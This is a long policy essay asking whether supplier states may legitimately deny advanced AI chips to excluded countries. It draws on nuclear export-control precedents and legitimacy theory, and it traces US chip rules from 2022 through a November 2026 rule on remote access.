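# Denying AI Compute to Excluded States: Is It Legitimate?

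## Supplier clubs, AI chips and the meaning of legitimacy

Companies and governments train and run artificial intelligence on processors called advanced AI chips. A few states control the supply and decide who else may buy them. Suppose a government outside that group wants 50,000 chips for a national data centre that will serve its hospitals, banks, universities and tax office. The supplying state can approve the sale, refuse it, cap the number or attach conditions. The buyer had no part in writing the rules and has few other suppliers to choose from. Whether the suppliers may do this, and on what terms, is a question of legitimacy. Legitimacy here means the right to set a rule that others have reason to respect, as distinct from the power to impose it.

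Exporting states have faced the question of legitimacy before, over nuclear and military goods. Critics among the non-aligned states (members of the Non-Aligned Movement and others that speak as neither allies nor adversaries of the suppliers) called the exporters' groups cartels. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* records this charge and rejects it. Controls on AI chips revive the dispute and make it harder to resolve, because the chips are used mainly for ordinary economic activity.

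### Compute and who supplies it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes mainly from advanced AI chips, which perform many simple multiplications in parallel. Operators link thousands of these chips together in data centres. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. In training, the chips adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. For the most capable models, this takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. In inference, the trained model answers a user or carries out a task. A single answer takes very little compute, but serving a billion users takes a lot. The same chip can usually do both jobs, so an export control official cannot tell from looking at a crate of chips whether they will be used for training or inference.

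A handful of states can control supply because a few companies dominate several steps of production. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the advanced chips. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of those designs, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply much of the specialised equipment and chemicals. A government with authority over any one of these steps can hold up the rest, and a newcomer would need years and many billions of dollars to replace even one. China makes its own AI chips, but in much smaller numbers.

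Nuclear technology has spread much more widely. In *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, Hibbs (2013) estimated that perhaps 150 countries produced goods that could count as dual-use nuclear items (civilian goods that also have military uses). Suppliers of AI chips therefore hold more power over their customers than most nuclear suppliers do today.

### Two supplier clubs

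A supplier club is a group of exporting states that agree on what to sell, to whom and on what conditions. Without this agreement, a rival can make a sale that another exporter has refused, so the first exporter loses the business and the buyer gets the goods anyway.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device, with meetings in London between Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) recounts how India extracted the plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. An earlier body, the Zangger Committee, had already listed nuclear exports that require safeguards, but it admitted only states that had joined or meant to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the NSG's founders also wanted France, which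 had not joined. The group published its first guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. In 1992, after the discovery that Iraq had diverted dual-use imports to a secret weapons programme, it added a second set for dual-use goods. It now has 48 member governments, which decide by consensus. The guidelines are not legally binding, so each government writes them into its own law and rules on its own licences. The group takes no collective decisions on licence applications, according to the members' account in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). In practice, regular consultation holds the group together. A government that refuses a dual-use export notifies the others, and any member that considers the same sale consults the one that refused.

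The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and its lists have separate categories for electronics and computers. It replaced COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies had coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc since 1949. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, COCOM's 17 members dissolved it in March 1994, and a wider group of 33 states, including Russia, had agreed on the new arrangement's founding document by July 1996. It now has 42 members, including India, which joined later. They decide by consensus, and each keeps full discretion over its own exports. China remains outside, and The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) notes that its admission would need the agreement of every current member.

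Neither club rests on a treaty of its own, which makes them easy to set up but hard to steer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that the war in Ukraine continued to strain all the main export control groups in 2025, though they still made small updates to their lists. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, attributes long delays at Wassenaar to the unanimity rule and describes a first American move towards ad hoc agreements with like-minded states. The older system has nonetheless begun to cover advanced chips. The European Commission added some advanced computing circuits, along with chipmaking equipment, to the EU's control list in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*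 (2026). The update brought the list into line with the clubs' decisions and with extra commitments that EU members had accepted at Wassenaar.

No formal club yet governs AI chips specifically. Since 2022 the United States has set most of the rules, and the Netherlands and Japan have adopted related controls on chipmaking equipment. "Compute club" here means any existing or proposed group of states that controls access to advanced AI chips. An excluded state is a non-member to which members refuse to supply chips, or for which they set a cap or licence requirement that members do not face.

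The legitimacy of a compute club depends partly on which earlier supplier club it resembles. COCOM was openly directed against a named adversary. The Wassenaar Arrangement is, by its own terms, not directed against any state or group of states, and the NSG applies its conditions for nuclear supply to members and outsiders alike. The members of a compute club modelled on COCOM would also have to justify it to the adversary's neighbours and trading partners, who would suffer some of the harm from a dispute they are not part of.

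### The nuclear treaty

The NSG has no treaty of its own, but it works alongside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states, meaning those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others. Hibbs writes that nearly all of its 190 parties understand it as a three-part bargain covering non-proliferation, access to civilian nuclear technology, and disarmament.

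The text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), supports this, though the three parts differ greatly in precision. Articles I to III bar the nuclear-weapon states from passing on their weapons, bar other states from acquiring any, and require those other states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Article III also forbids any party to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply, which is the legal basis of nuclear export control. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

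Article IV concerns peaceful uses, the treaty's term for civilian uses of a technology that also has military ones. Its first paragraph protects an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", so long as the state keeps to Articles I and II. This is mostly a right to be free from interference. The second paragraph adds a duty to help. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", and those in a position to do so must help others develop civilian uses, with regard to the needs of poorer regions. The article doesn't specify how much help is owed, at what price, by when or from which supplier. On one reading, known as the Article IV bargain, states gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for this access.

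States outside the chip supply chain cannot cite any such text. They have signed no agreement limiting their own use of AI, and no one has promised them chips.

### General-purpose technology and the civilian share

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts its users to reorganise their work around it. Electricity is the standard example, and most of its gains came from adoption in factories, homes and offices outside the power industry. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a state that cannot get compute loses some productivity in many industries, and the loss may grow as other countries adapt their firms and public services sooner.

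The ratio of civilian to military use matters because refusing an export blocks every use of the item in order to prevent some of them. Refusing a gas centrifuge for enriching uranium causes little civilian loss in most countries, because few plan to enrich. For dual-use goods, the NSG's members also try to limit the civilian loss. Their list describes items in narrow technical detail, and licensing officers consider the stated end use, the buyer's record and the risk of diversion. According to Reitmann, about 2% of the European Union's exports in 2022 fell under export controls of any kind, and governments refused 0.04%. These figures suggest that the older controls left most trade unaffected, but they do not measure the harm refusals cause. A single missing component can stop a project worth far more than the component, and buyers who expect a refusal may never apply.

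With AI chips the proportions are reversed. Most are in commercial data centres, and the same chip can help design a weapon or sort insurance claims. Unless someone finds a way to tell these uses apart, any control strict enough to stop the weapons work will also stop a great deal of ordinary work.

This argument has two limits. A state without chips can still pay for access to models that run in someone else's data centre, so denying it chips does not fully deny it AI, although it does leave the state dependent on the owner's terms. A small military share could also outweigh a large civilian one if the potential harm were grave enough. Still, the large civilian share makes denial more harmful, and those who favour denial have to show that it achieves enough to justify that harm.

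### Legitimacy and acceptance

Arguments about supplier clubs often confuse two senses of legitimacy. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Here, "legitimacy" has the normative meaning, and "acceptance" means that states in fact treat a rule as rightful, which we can observe in their votes, statements and compliance.

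States may accept a supplier club that isn't justified, or reject one that is. Hibbs's warning that the NSG "may be viewed as illegitimate" while the nuclear powers keep their weapons and withhold technology is a claim about acceptance. Reitmann replies to the critics that two UN reviews in 2022 contained no evidence of unnecessary harm to peaceful trade. That reply bears on whether their complaint is justified, so Hibbs and Reitmann could both be right.

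It is also hard to tell from a state's compliance whether it accepts the rules as legitimate. Many states outside the NSG apply its guidelines, and some of them may think the guidelines rightful. But a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to have effective export controls, and Reitmann observes that copying a tested set of rules saves a small government a good deal of work. It would be rash to count compliance for the sake of convenience as consent.

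Suppliers can object that legitimacy is the wrong word here, because they rule nobody and merely decline to sell, as any state may. The NSG's members take roughly this position when they call export decisions the prerogative of every state. It is hard to maintain once sales come with conditions. For Buchanan and Keohane, ruling includes making rules and attaching penalties to non-compliance or benefits to compliance. A club that sells reactors only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities is doing that, and so is a compute club that sells chips only to countries that accept inspections or keep out Chinese equipment. A flat refusal with no conditions is less clearly a form of ruling, though even then the club usually wants outsiders to refrain from smuggling and re-export. For a state in that position, the question of legitimacy is whether it has a moral reason to refrain,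 beyond fear of the penalty.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without the consent of every state, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to confer, and a rule of universal consent would give tyrannies a veto. They also reject the view that global institutions must be democratic, which they think is impossible for now because there is no global public to vote. They do keep a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. Excluding a democracy is therefore a bigger problem for a compute club than excluding a dictatorship. They don't require an institution to be fully just, because people disagree too much about justice and progress towards it needs working institutions.

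### Five tests

Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in mind, so their standard needs some adapting to fit a club of exporters. The international lawyer Thomas Franck, who wrote on the legitimacy and fairness of international rules in the 1990s, supplies part of what is missing, and the NPT supplies a little more. (Buchanan and Keohane admire Franck's 1990 book, *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations*, but think it does not separate legitimacy clearly enough from acceptance.) Together, these sources yield five tests, and failing one does not by itself make a club illegitimate. Buchanan and Keohane likewise hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of their criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them, and that failing one may be excusable when the alternatives are grim.

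1. The suppliers give reasons that excluded states could accept. This comes from Buchanan and Keohane's demand for public justification, under which those in charge must defend their more consequential policies openly and critics must be able to check whether the defence holds up. "These chips would help to build a weapon that threatens you too" is a reason of the right kind. "We would like our companies to stay ahead" is not, at least from the standpoint of the country that is to stay behind. Secrecy makes the test harder to pass, since the evidence for a refusal is often classified. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that persistently withholds such information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car.

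2. They treat like cases alike. Franck called this coherence: a rule loses its pull when its makers apply it differently to states in the same position without a principled reason. Buchanan and Keohane reach a similar point through what they call institutional integrity, and cite evidence that the IMF in the 1990s went easier on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. Among supplier clubs the standing example is the NSG's decision in 2008 to exempt India, which has never joined the NPT, from the requirement of safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India gave undertakings in return, including a separation of its civilian and military facilities. The test would be whether another state that gave the same undertakings could expect the same terms.

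3. They restrict no more than the purpose needs. No test of this name appears in Buchanan and Keohane. The nearest thing is their criterion of comparative benefit, which counts against an institution if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of transition. A narrower control that gave the same security and spared more civilian use would be such an alternative. The UNODA text of the NPT has a more direct source: Article III requires that safeguards avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development. The NSG's members have likewise made it their aim that controls should not hinder peaceful nuclear trade unjustly.

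4. Those affected have a voice. Accountability is not enough by itself, Buchanan and Keohane argue, because it may run to the wrong people. They give the example of the World Bank, which has long answered to its biggest donors and much less to those who live with its decisions. The NSG's members acknowledge in the IAEA circular that outsiders object to requirements "made without their participation", and say that they understand why. How much voice is enough remains open. Buchanan and Keohane do not, for the present, insist that everyone affected take part, and Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, holds that an institution can have some legitimacy because of the good it does, even without democracy or free and fair agreement. A club could lean on that argument, but only as far as the good it does is real.

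5. Benefits reach the excluded. In Franck's account of fairness, an inequality in who gets a good is defensible only if it also brings advantages to those who get less. Buchanan and Keohane's version is narrower. If the WTO claims to spread the gains of trade to all its members and then consistently shuts out the weaker ones, they write, its claim to legitimacy suffers. That catches an institution which breaks its word, and a compute club that had promised nothing would slip past it. They also warn against what they call duty dumping, the habit of assigning a duty to whoever happens to have the means to fulfil it. That the chip-making states could share compute does not show that they owe it to anyone. An argument for benefit sharing (deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's gains through resources, model access or money) therefore needs a further premise. It might be a promise,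 like the one in Article IV, or it might be the claim that a group which closes off every other source of a necessity takes on obligations by doing so.

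## How the United States has rationed AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and told its officials to refuse applications by default. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States. The department claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule covers almost every advanced chip, so the department can decide whether chips made in Taiwan may go to a data centre in Malaysia.

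Since 2023, officials have used total processing performance (TPP) to determine which chips count as advanced. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The Nvidia H100, for some time the standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

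In October 2023, the department extended the licence requirement to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. These were the first controls on states that were not themselves the target. The Gulf states wanted many chips and had close ties with China. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), American officials feared that Chinese institutions would rent computing power from data centres there, or set up shell companies to buy the chips. Exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) therefore needed a licence mainly because of what Chinese institutions might do there.

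G42, an Emirati technology company, got its licences after months of negotiation. It sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. The Biden administration considered the deal a success because it had drawn an important regional state away from Chinese suppliers. But the negotiations were slow and frustrated most of those involved. Officials concluded that they could not bargain like this with every country that wanted a data centre, and began to write a general rule.

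### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule took legal effect that day, but companies had until 15 May to comply (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). Public comments were also due by 15 May. Foreign governments could submit them too, but only after the rule had taken effect.

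The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave the official reasons in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It warned that more capable AI could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said he also wanted the infrastructure for frontier training, the very large computing runs that produce the most capable models, to stay in the United States and closely allied countries. An excluded state could want to prevent these dangerous uses and still see no reason to accept that the infrastructure should be kept there.

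The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips almost without restriction: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The United States still refused by default to license exports to states under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. All other countries, a majority of the world's, were in a middle group with a quota.

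Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Officials would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached its quota, then refuse any more. An H100 is rated at 15,800 TPP, so the quota was equivalent to 50,000 H100s. It would cover fewer newer chips, because their ratings are higher.

A company could also import a limited number of chips each year without a licence, and these did not count against the country's allocation. A government could double the allocation by signing an agreement with Washington.

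| Route for a buyer in the middle group | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per company per year | about 27 million | about 1,700 |
| Country's default allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Country's allocation after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |

For most countries, 50,000 chips would have been plenty. Most data centres hold far fewer, according to a later Carnegie Endowment article, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But the quota did not depend on population. India would have had one chip for roughly every 29,000 people, while Luxembourg would have had one for every 13 or so. According to the article, India was likely to reach its limit quickly. A government that bought 50,000 chips for one national data centre would have used up its country's quota,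 leaving none for private companies that needed a licence.

### Trusted companies and the limits on American firms

A data centre operator could import chips without them counting against the country's quota if the Commerce Department had vetted it in advance as a "validated end user". One of the two kinds of approval, the "national" one, was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed states, and let them build up to a set scale in a named country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists some of the conditions, which covered the company's ownership, staff and supply chain, and included FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest cybersecurity standard for its own cloud suppliers. Applicants also had to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights.

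The other kind, the "universal" approval, was for companies from the United States and the 18 favoured countries. One authorisation let such a company build in most of the world, within limits on how it spread its chips:

- at least 75% had to stay in the United States and the favoured countries;
- no more than 7% could go to any single country outside that group;
- a company with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least half at home.

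An American cloud company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. Those 70,000 would have exceeded the 50,000 that the country's own buyers could together have imported under ordinary licences over three years, though a local company with national approval could have added to the local total. The rule would therefore have kept less compute out of a middle-group country than the quota alone suggests. But foreign companies would have owned much of that compute, and the country's hospitals and banks would have rented it on terms set by the owners and, through them, by the US government.

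The Carnegie Endowment's first article says this was deliberate and that American officials wanted the big cloud companies to act as gatekeepers. There is a security argument for that, since the US government can inspect and punish American companies more easily than a company in Jakarta or Warsaw. But it also gave the American companies a commercial advantage over local rivals, and a foreign government had no obvious way to tell how much of the rule was meant for security and how much for commercial advantage.

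The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of sufficiently powerful models that developers keep private. No model at the time was powerful enough to be covered. Other governments noticed the limits on chips instead.

### How the capped governments reacted

The 18-member list divided alliances that the United States had built. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, almost two dozen NATO members fell into the middle group, including Poland and Portugal. Switzerland and Israel were also in it. Ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list and 17 did not, although all 27 belong to a single market.

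On the day of the announcement, two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, issued a joint statement of concern about the limits on some member states. They argued that it was in America's interest to let the whole EU buy chips without limits, because the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India and Israel also complained because they were not in the most favoured group.

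These complaints are mostly about which countries were on the list. The Commission objected to Europeans being left off, without disputing Washington's right to ration chips. Franck's test of coherence, that like cases be treated alike, describes the grievance well. Poland and Portugal were excluded although they belong to the same alliance as Spain and Norway, which were on the list. According to the Carnegie article, the excluded European states presented little risk of smuggling or misuse.

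The rule let a government negotiate a larger quota but did not say how a country could join the favoured group. The Carnegie article recommended that any replacement offer that possibility, partly to weaken the impression that the policy was meant to exclude the Global South permanently. However, it advised against publishing the exact conditions, because vagueness would help American negotiators. That may be good bargaining, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an excluded state should be able to check why it is excluded and what would change the decision.

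### Repeal without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation by burdening companies with paperwork (Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied hard against it) and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The second reason partly addressed the capped states' complaint, but the department treated their resentment as a problem for American diplomacy and did not concede that the tiers had been unfair.

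The Diffusion Rule was never enforced. No country reached its quota, and no official refused a licence because of one. The rule may have altered some investment plans between January and May 2025, but the harm from its rationing was only forecast. It is better evidence of what the US government was prepared to do, and of how its partners responded to learning this.

The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes continuing doubt during that time about which provisions still applied, since some had restated older guidance. In the spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the bureau promised a replacement, a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad, and in February 2026 it sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White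 House for review, according to the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). The rule that repealed the old one, nine months later, had a different title and a narrower purpose.

### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration went back to bargaining with one state at a time. President Trump visited the Gulf in the week of the rescission, and the agreements announced there were far larger than the Diffusion Rule's default quota would have allowed. The United States and the UAE agreed to build a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. The press reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 chips to Humain, a new state-backed AI company.

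The licences took longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so either approval was worth more than the 50,000 H100s that a whole middle-group country would have had by default for three years. (Under the Diffusion Rule both companies could have applied for a separate allocation as validated end users, so the comparison is a little unfair to the older rule.)

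The deals show that once the tiers were gone, a state with money, energy and something else that Washington wanted could obtain a great many chips. The week before the rescission, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that negotiating deals one by one would overload the government. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange the G42 deal and had still failed to reach a wider agreement with the UAE, and the Commerce and State departments did not have the staff to negotiate dozens of such deals at once. Small and poor countries would presumably wait longest, because they have less to offer and negotiators with limited time will begin with the Gulf.

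In January 2026 the department also relaxed its policy towards China itself, moving some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

### The rule of November 2026

Smuggling led the United States to return to general rules. In early November 2026 the press reported on ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was acting, after reports that it had knowingly ignored the smuggling. The department issued an interim final rule on 16 November,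 the day President Trump left on a trip that was to include a meeting with Xi Jinping. The rule took effect on 19 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau, with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, under an executive order.) The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are barred from buying.

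The first part of the rule applies to data centres everywhere, including those in allied countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed state. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. That is less than half of what a single company could have imported each year without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the total can cover several data centres if the operator has linked them to work as one. An operator that takes on such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Operators that served them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos,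 on the ground that they pose less of a threat.

The second part now requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), justifies this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but later calls the same risk "unacceptable", which is a different standard and a more serious accusation. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

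Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the department receives regular reports on the chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The Diffusion Rule also favoured American companies, but it barred them from putting more than 7% of their chips in any one middle-group country. The new rule has no such limit. An American cloud company can put any number of chips in São Paulo, while a Brazilian university there has to apply.

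The rule sets no quotas. According to Lucas (2026), in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, officials review each application to ship to Brazil individually, in light of US national security. For a buyer, this could be better or worse than a cap. Brazil does not have to stop at 50,000 chips, but it also can't count on officials presuming approval up to that number, which makes planning harder than it would have been under the old figure.

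The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and confirms that the government never enforced it. A few of its provisions survive, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The older licence requirements for the Middle East and Central Asia also apply again, so the Gulf states still need individual approvals.

### The replies of the five governments

None of the five governments publicly rejected the rule in its first days. Thailand came closest to endorsing it. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was prepared and did not want to be a transshipment point for American goods going to China. She also promised to look more closely at data centres (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment. Earlier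 in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks with the processors missing.

On 13 November, before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had been re-exported, and whether that was legal. After the announcement, it asked the United States for clarification. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that Malaysian businesses also wanted clarification from their own government, along with help to cushion the effects.

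Singapore had the most at stake because Megaspeed has its headquarters there. On 16 November, its government called the country a trusted business hub and said it does not condone companies that use Singapore to break other countries' laws. The next day, the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said she would work to secure "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) also reports a complaint from the home affairs ministry that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's own investigations, despite repeated requests. If that is right, Washington put Singapore on a list of risky destinations while doing little to help it reduce the risk. By 18 November, the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to American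 technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

Brazil's case is the hardest to explain from the published record. The four Asian countries lie close to known smuggling routes, and officials in at least two of them were already tracing missing chips. Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. One possible reason is a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, which Souza links to the new rule in *Data center no Brasil*. But the first part of the rule already covers data centres that serve Chinese companies, wherever they are, so it isn't clear what requiring a licence for every other Brazilian buyer adds.

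Those other buyers may include the Brazilian state. Brazil's science ministry plans to spend about one billion reais on AI computing capacity at a national laboratory, and Queiroz points out that the purchase could need American approval even after Brazil has found the money and chosen a supplier. The Brazilian software industry association immediately objected to the advantage for American companies. The government was more cautious and said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

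These mild replies are weak evidence that the governments accepted the rule, though Thailand may well accept at least its purpose. The replies came within days of the announcement, from governments that hoped to keep buying the chips, and states that tolerate evasion risk penalties under the rule. A government that thought the rule illegitimate would have had good reason to reply in much the same way. The clearest objections came from people with less to lose, such as the Brazilian software companies, and concerned the exemption for American firms more than the effort to stop smuggling.

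The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. As in 2025, the department invited comments on a rule it had already decided to put into force.

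## The case for denial: security and catastrophic risk

American officials have defended their chip controls with two arguments, which they seldom separate. The rivalry argument is that AI will determine which states are rich and which can win wars, so a supplier may withhold it from adversaries and from anyone who would pass it on to them. The catastrophic-risk argument is that sufficiently capable AI could endanger everyone, so the chance of disaster is smaller if fewer actors have it. For example, when the White House announced the Diffusion Rule, it warned about weapons of mass destruction and then said it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

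### The rivalry argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how chips could become a source of national power. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.) They expect large numbers of AI agents to do the work of a skilled workforce, so a country's output would depend less on its population and more on how many chips it had to run the agents. The military stakes are higher. An AI system that could locate submarines in the deep ocean, or every mobile missile launcher, would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state far enough ahead in AI might dictate terms to all the others.

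An early lead may also grow. The Center for a New American Security's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can train the best systems, run them at scale and carry out more of the experiments that produce the next improvement. If that is right, even controls that let some compute through are worth having, because each delay puts the rival further behind.

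Controls also work only if the rival cannot easily replace what it is denied. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models in the previous year on American hardware. Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, was expected to produce about 805,000 in 2025, well short of domestic demand. The first figure shows both how much China depended on American chips and how many it had obtained. Smugglers brought in tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips in 2024, and ByteDance and Alibaba were using large numbers of American chips in Malaysian data centres. To defenders of the controls, this explains why the controls had to extend beyond China.

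CNAS would keep the most powerful computing in the United States and its closest allies, deny China anything of real military or strategic value, and supply other partners with compute below the frontier. It does not want a general embargo, and it warns that too many refusals would push customers towards other suppliers.

The moral basis for denying compute is self-defence. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states have no central authority above them and cannot count on help, so each tries to preserve its power relative to others. On this view, a supplier that refuses to sell chips to an adversary owes it no more explanation than if it had refused to sell ammunition.

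But every state can appeal to self-defence. If the United States may withhold chips to protect itself, China may build its own and Malaysia may buy from whoever will sell. The rivalry argument can show that a supplier does no wrong by refusing, but not that anyone else has a duty to respect the refusal, for example by policing re-exports. A claim to legitimacy must establish that duty too. States that share the supplier's fear of the adversary are an exception. CNAS appeals to them when it says that American leadership would base the AI transition on "trusted democratic technologies". That may persuade Japan or Poland, but it is less likely to persuade a government that trades heavily with China and has chosen neither side.

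### The catastrophic-risk argument

In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far worse with an AI system that guided it through designing and spreading a pathogen. They also expect AI to help such groups attack power grids and waterworks, which in early 2025 they thought only states and highly skilled operatives could do.

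Supporters of denial think wide access would help attackers more than defenders, at least with engineered viruses and attacks on utilities' software. An engineered virus would spread before anyone had a cure. Utilities often leave known flaws in old software unfixed for years, because they cannot shut the system down or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Someone might also lose control of a powerful AI system or release one deliberately, and even one such event might do irreversible damage, so everyone's safety would depend on the least careful holder.

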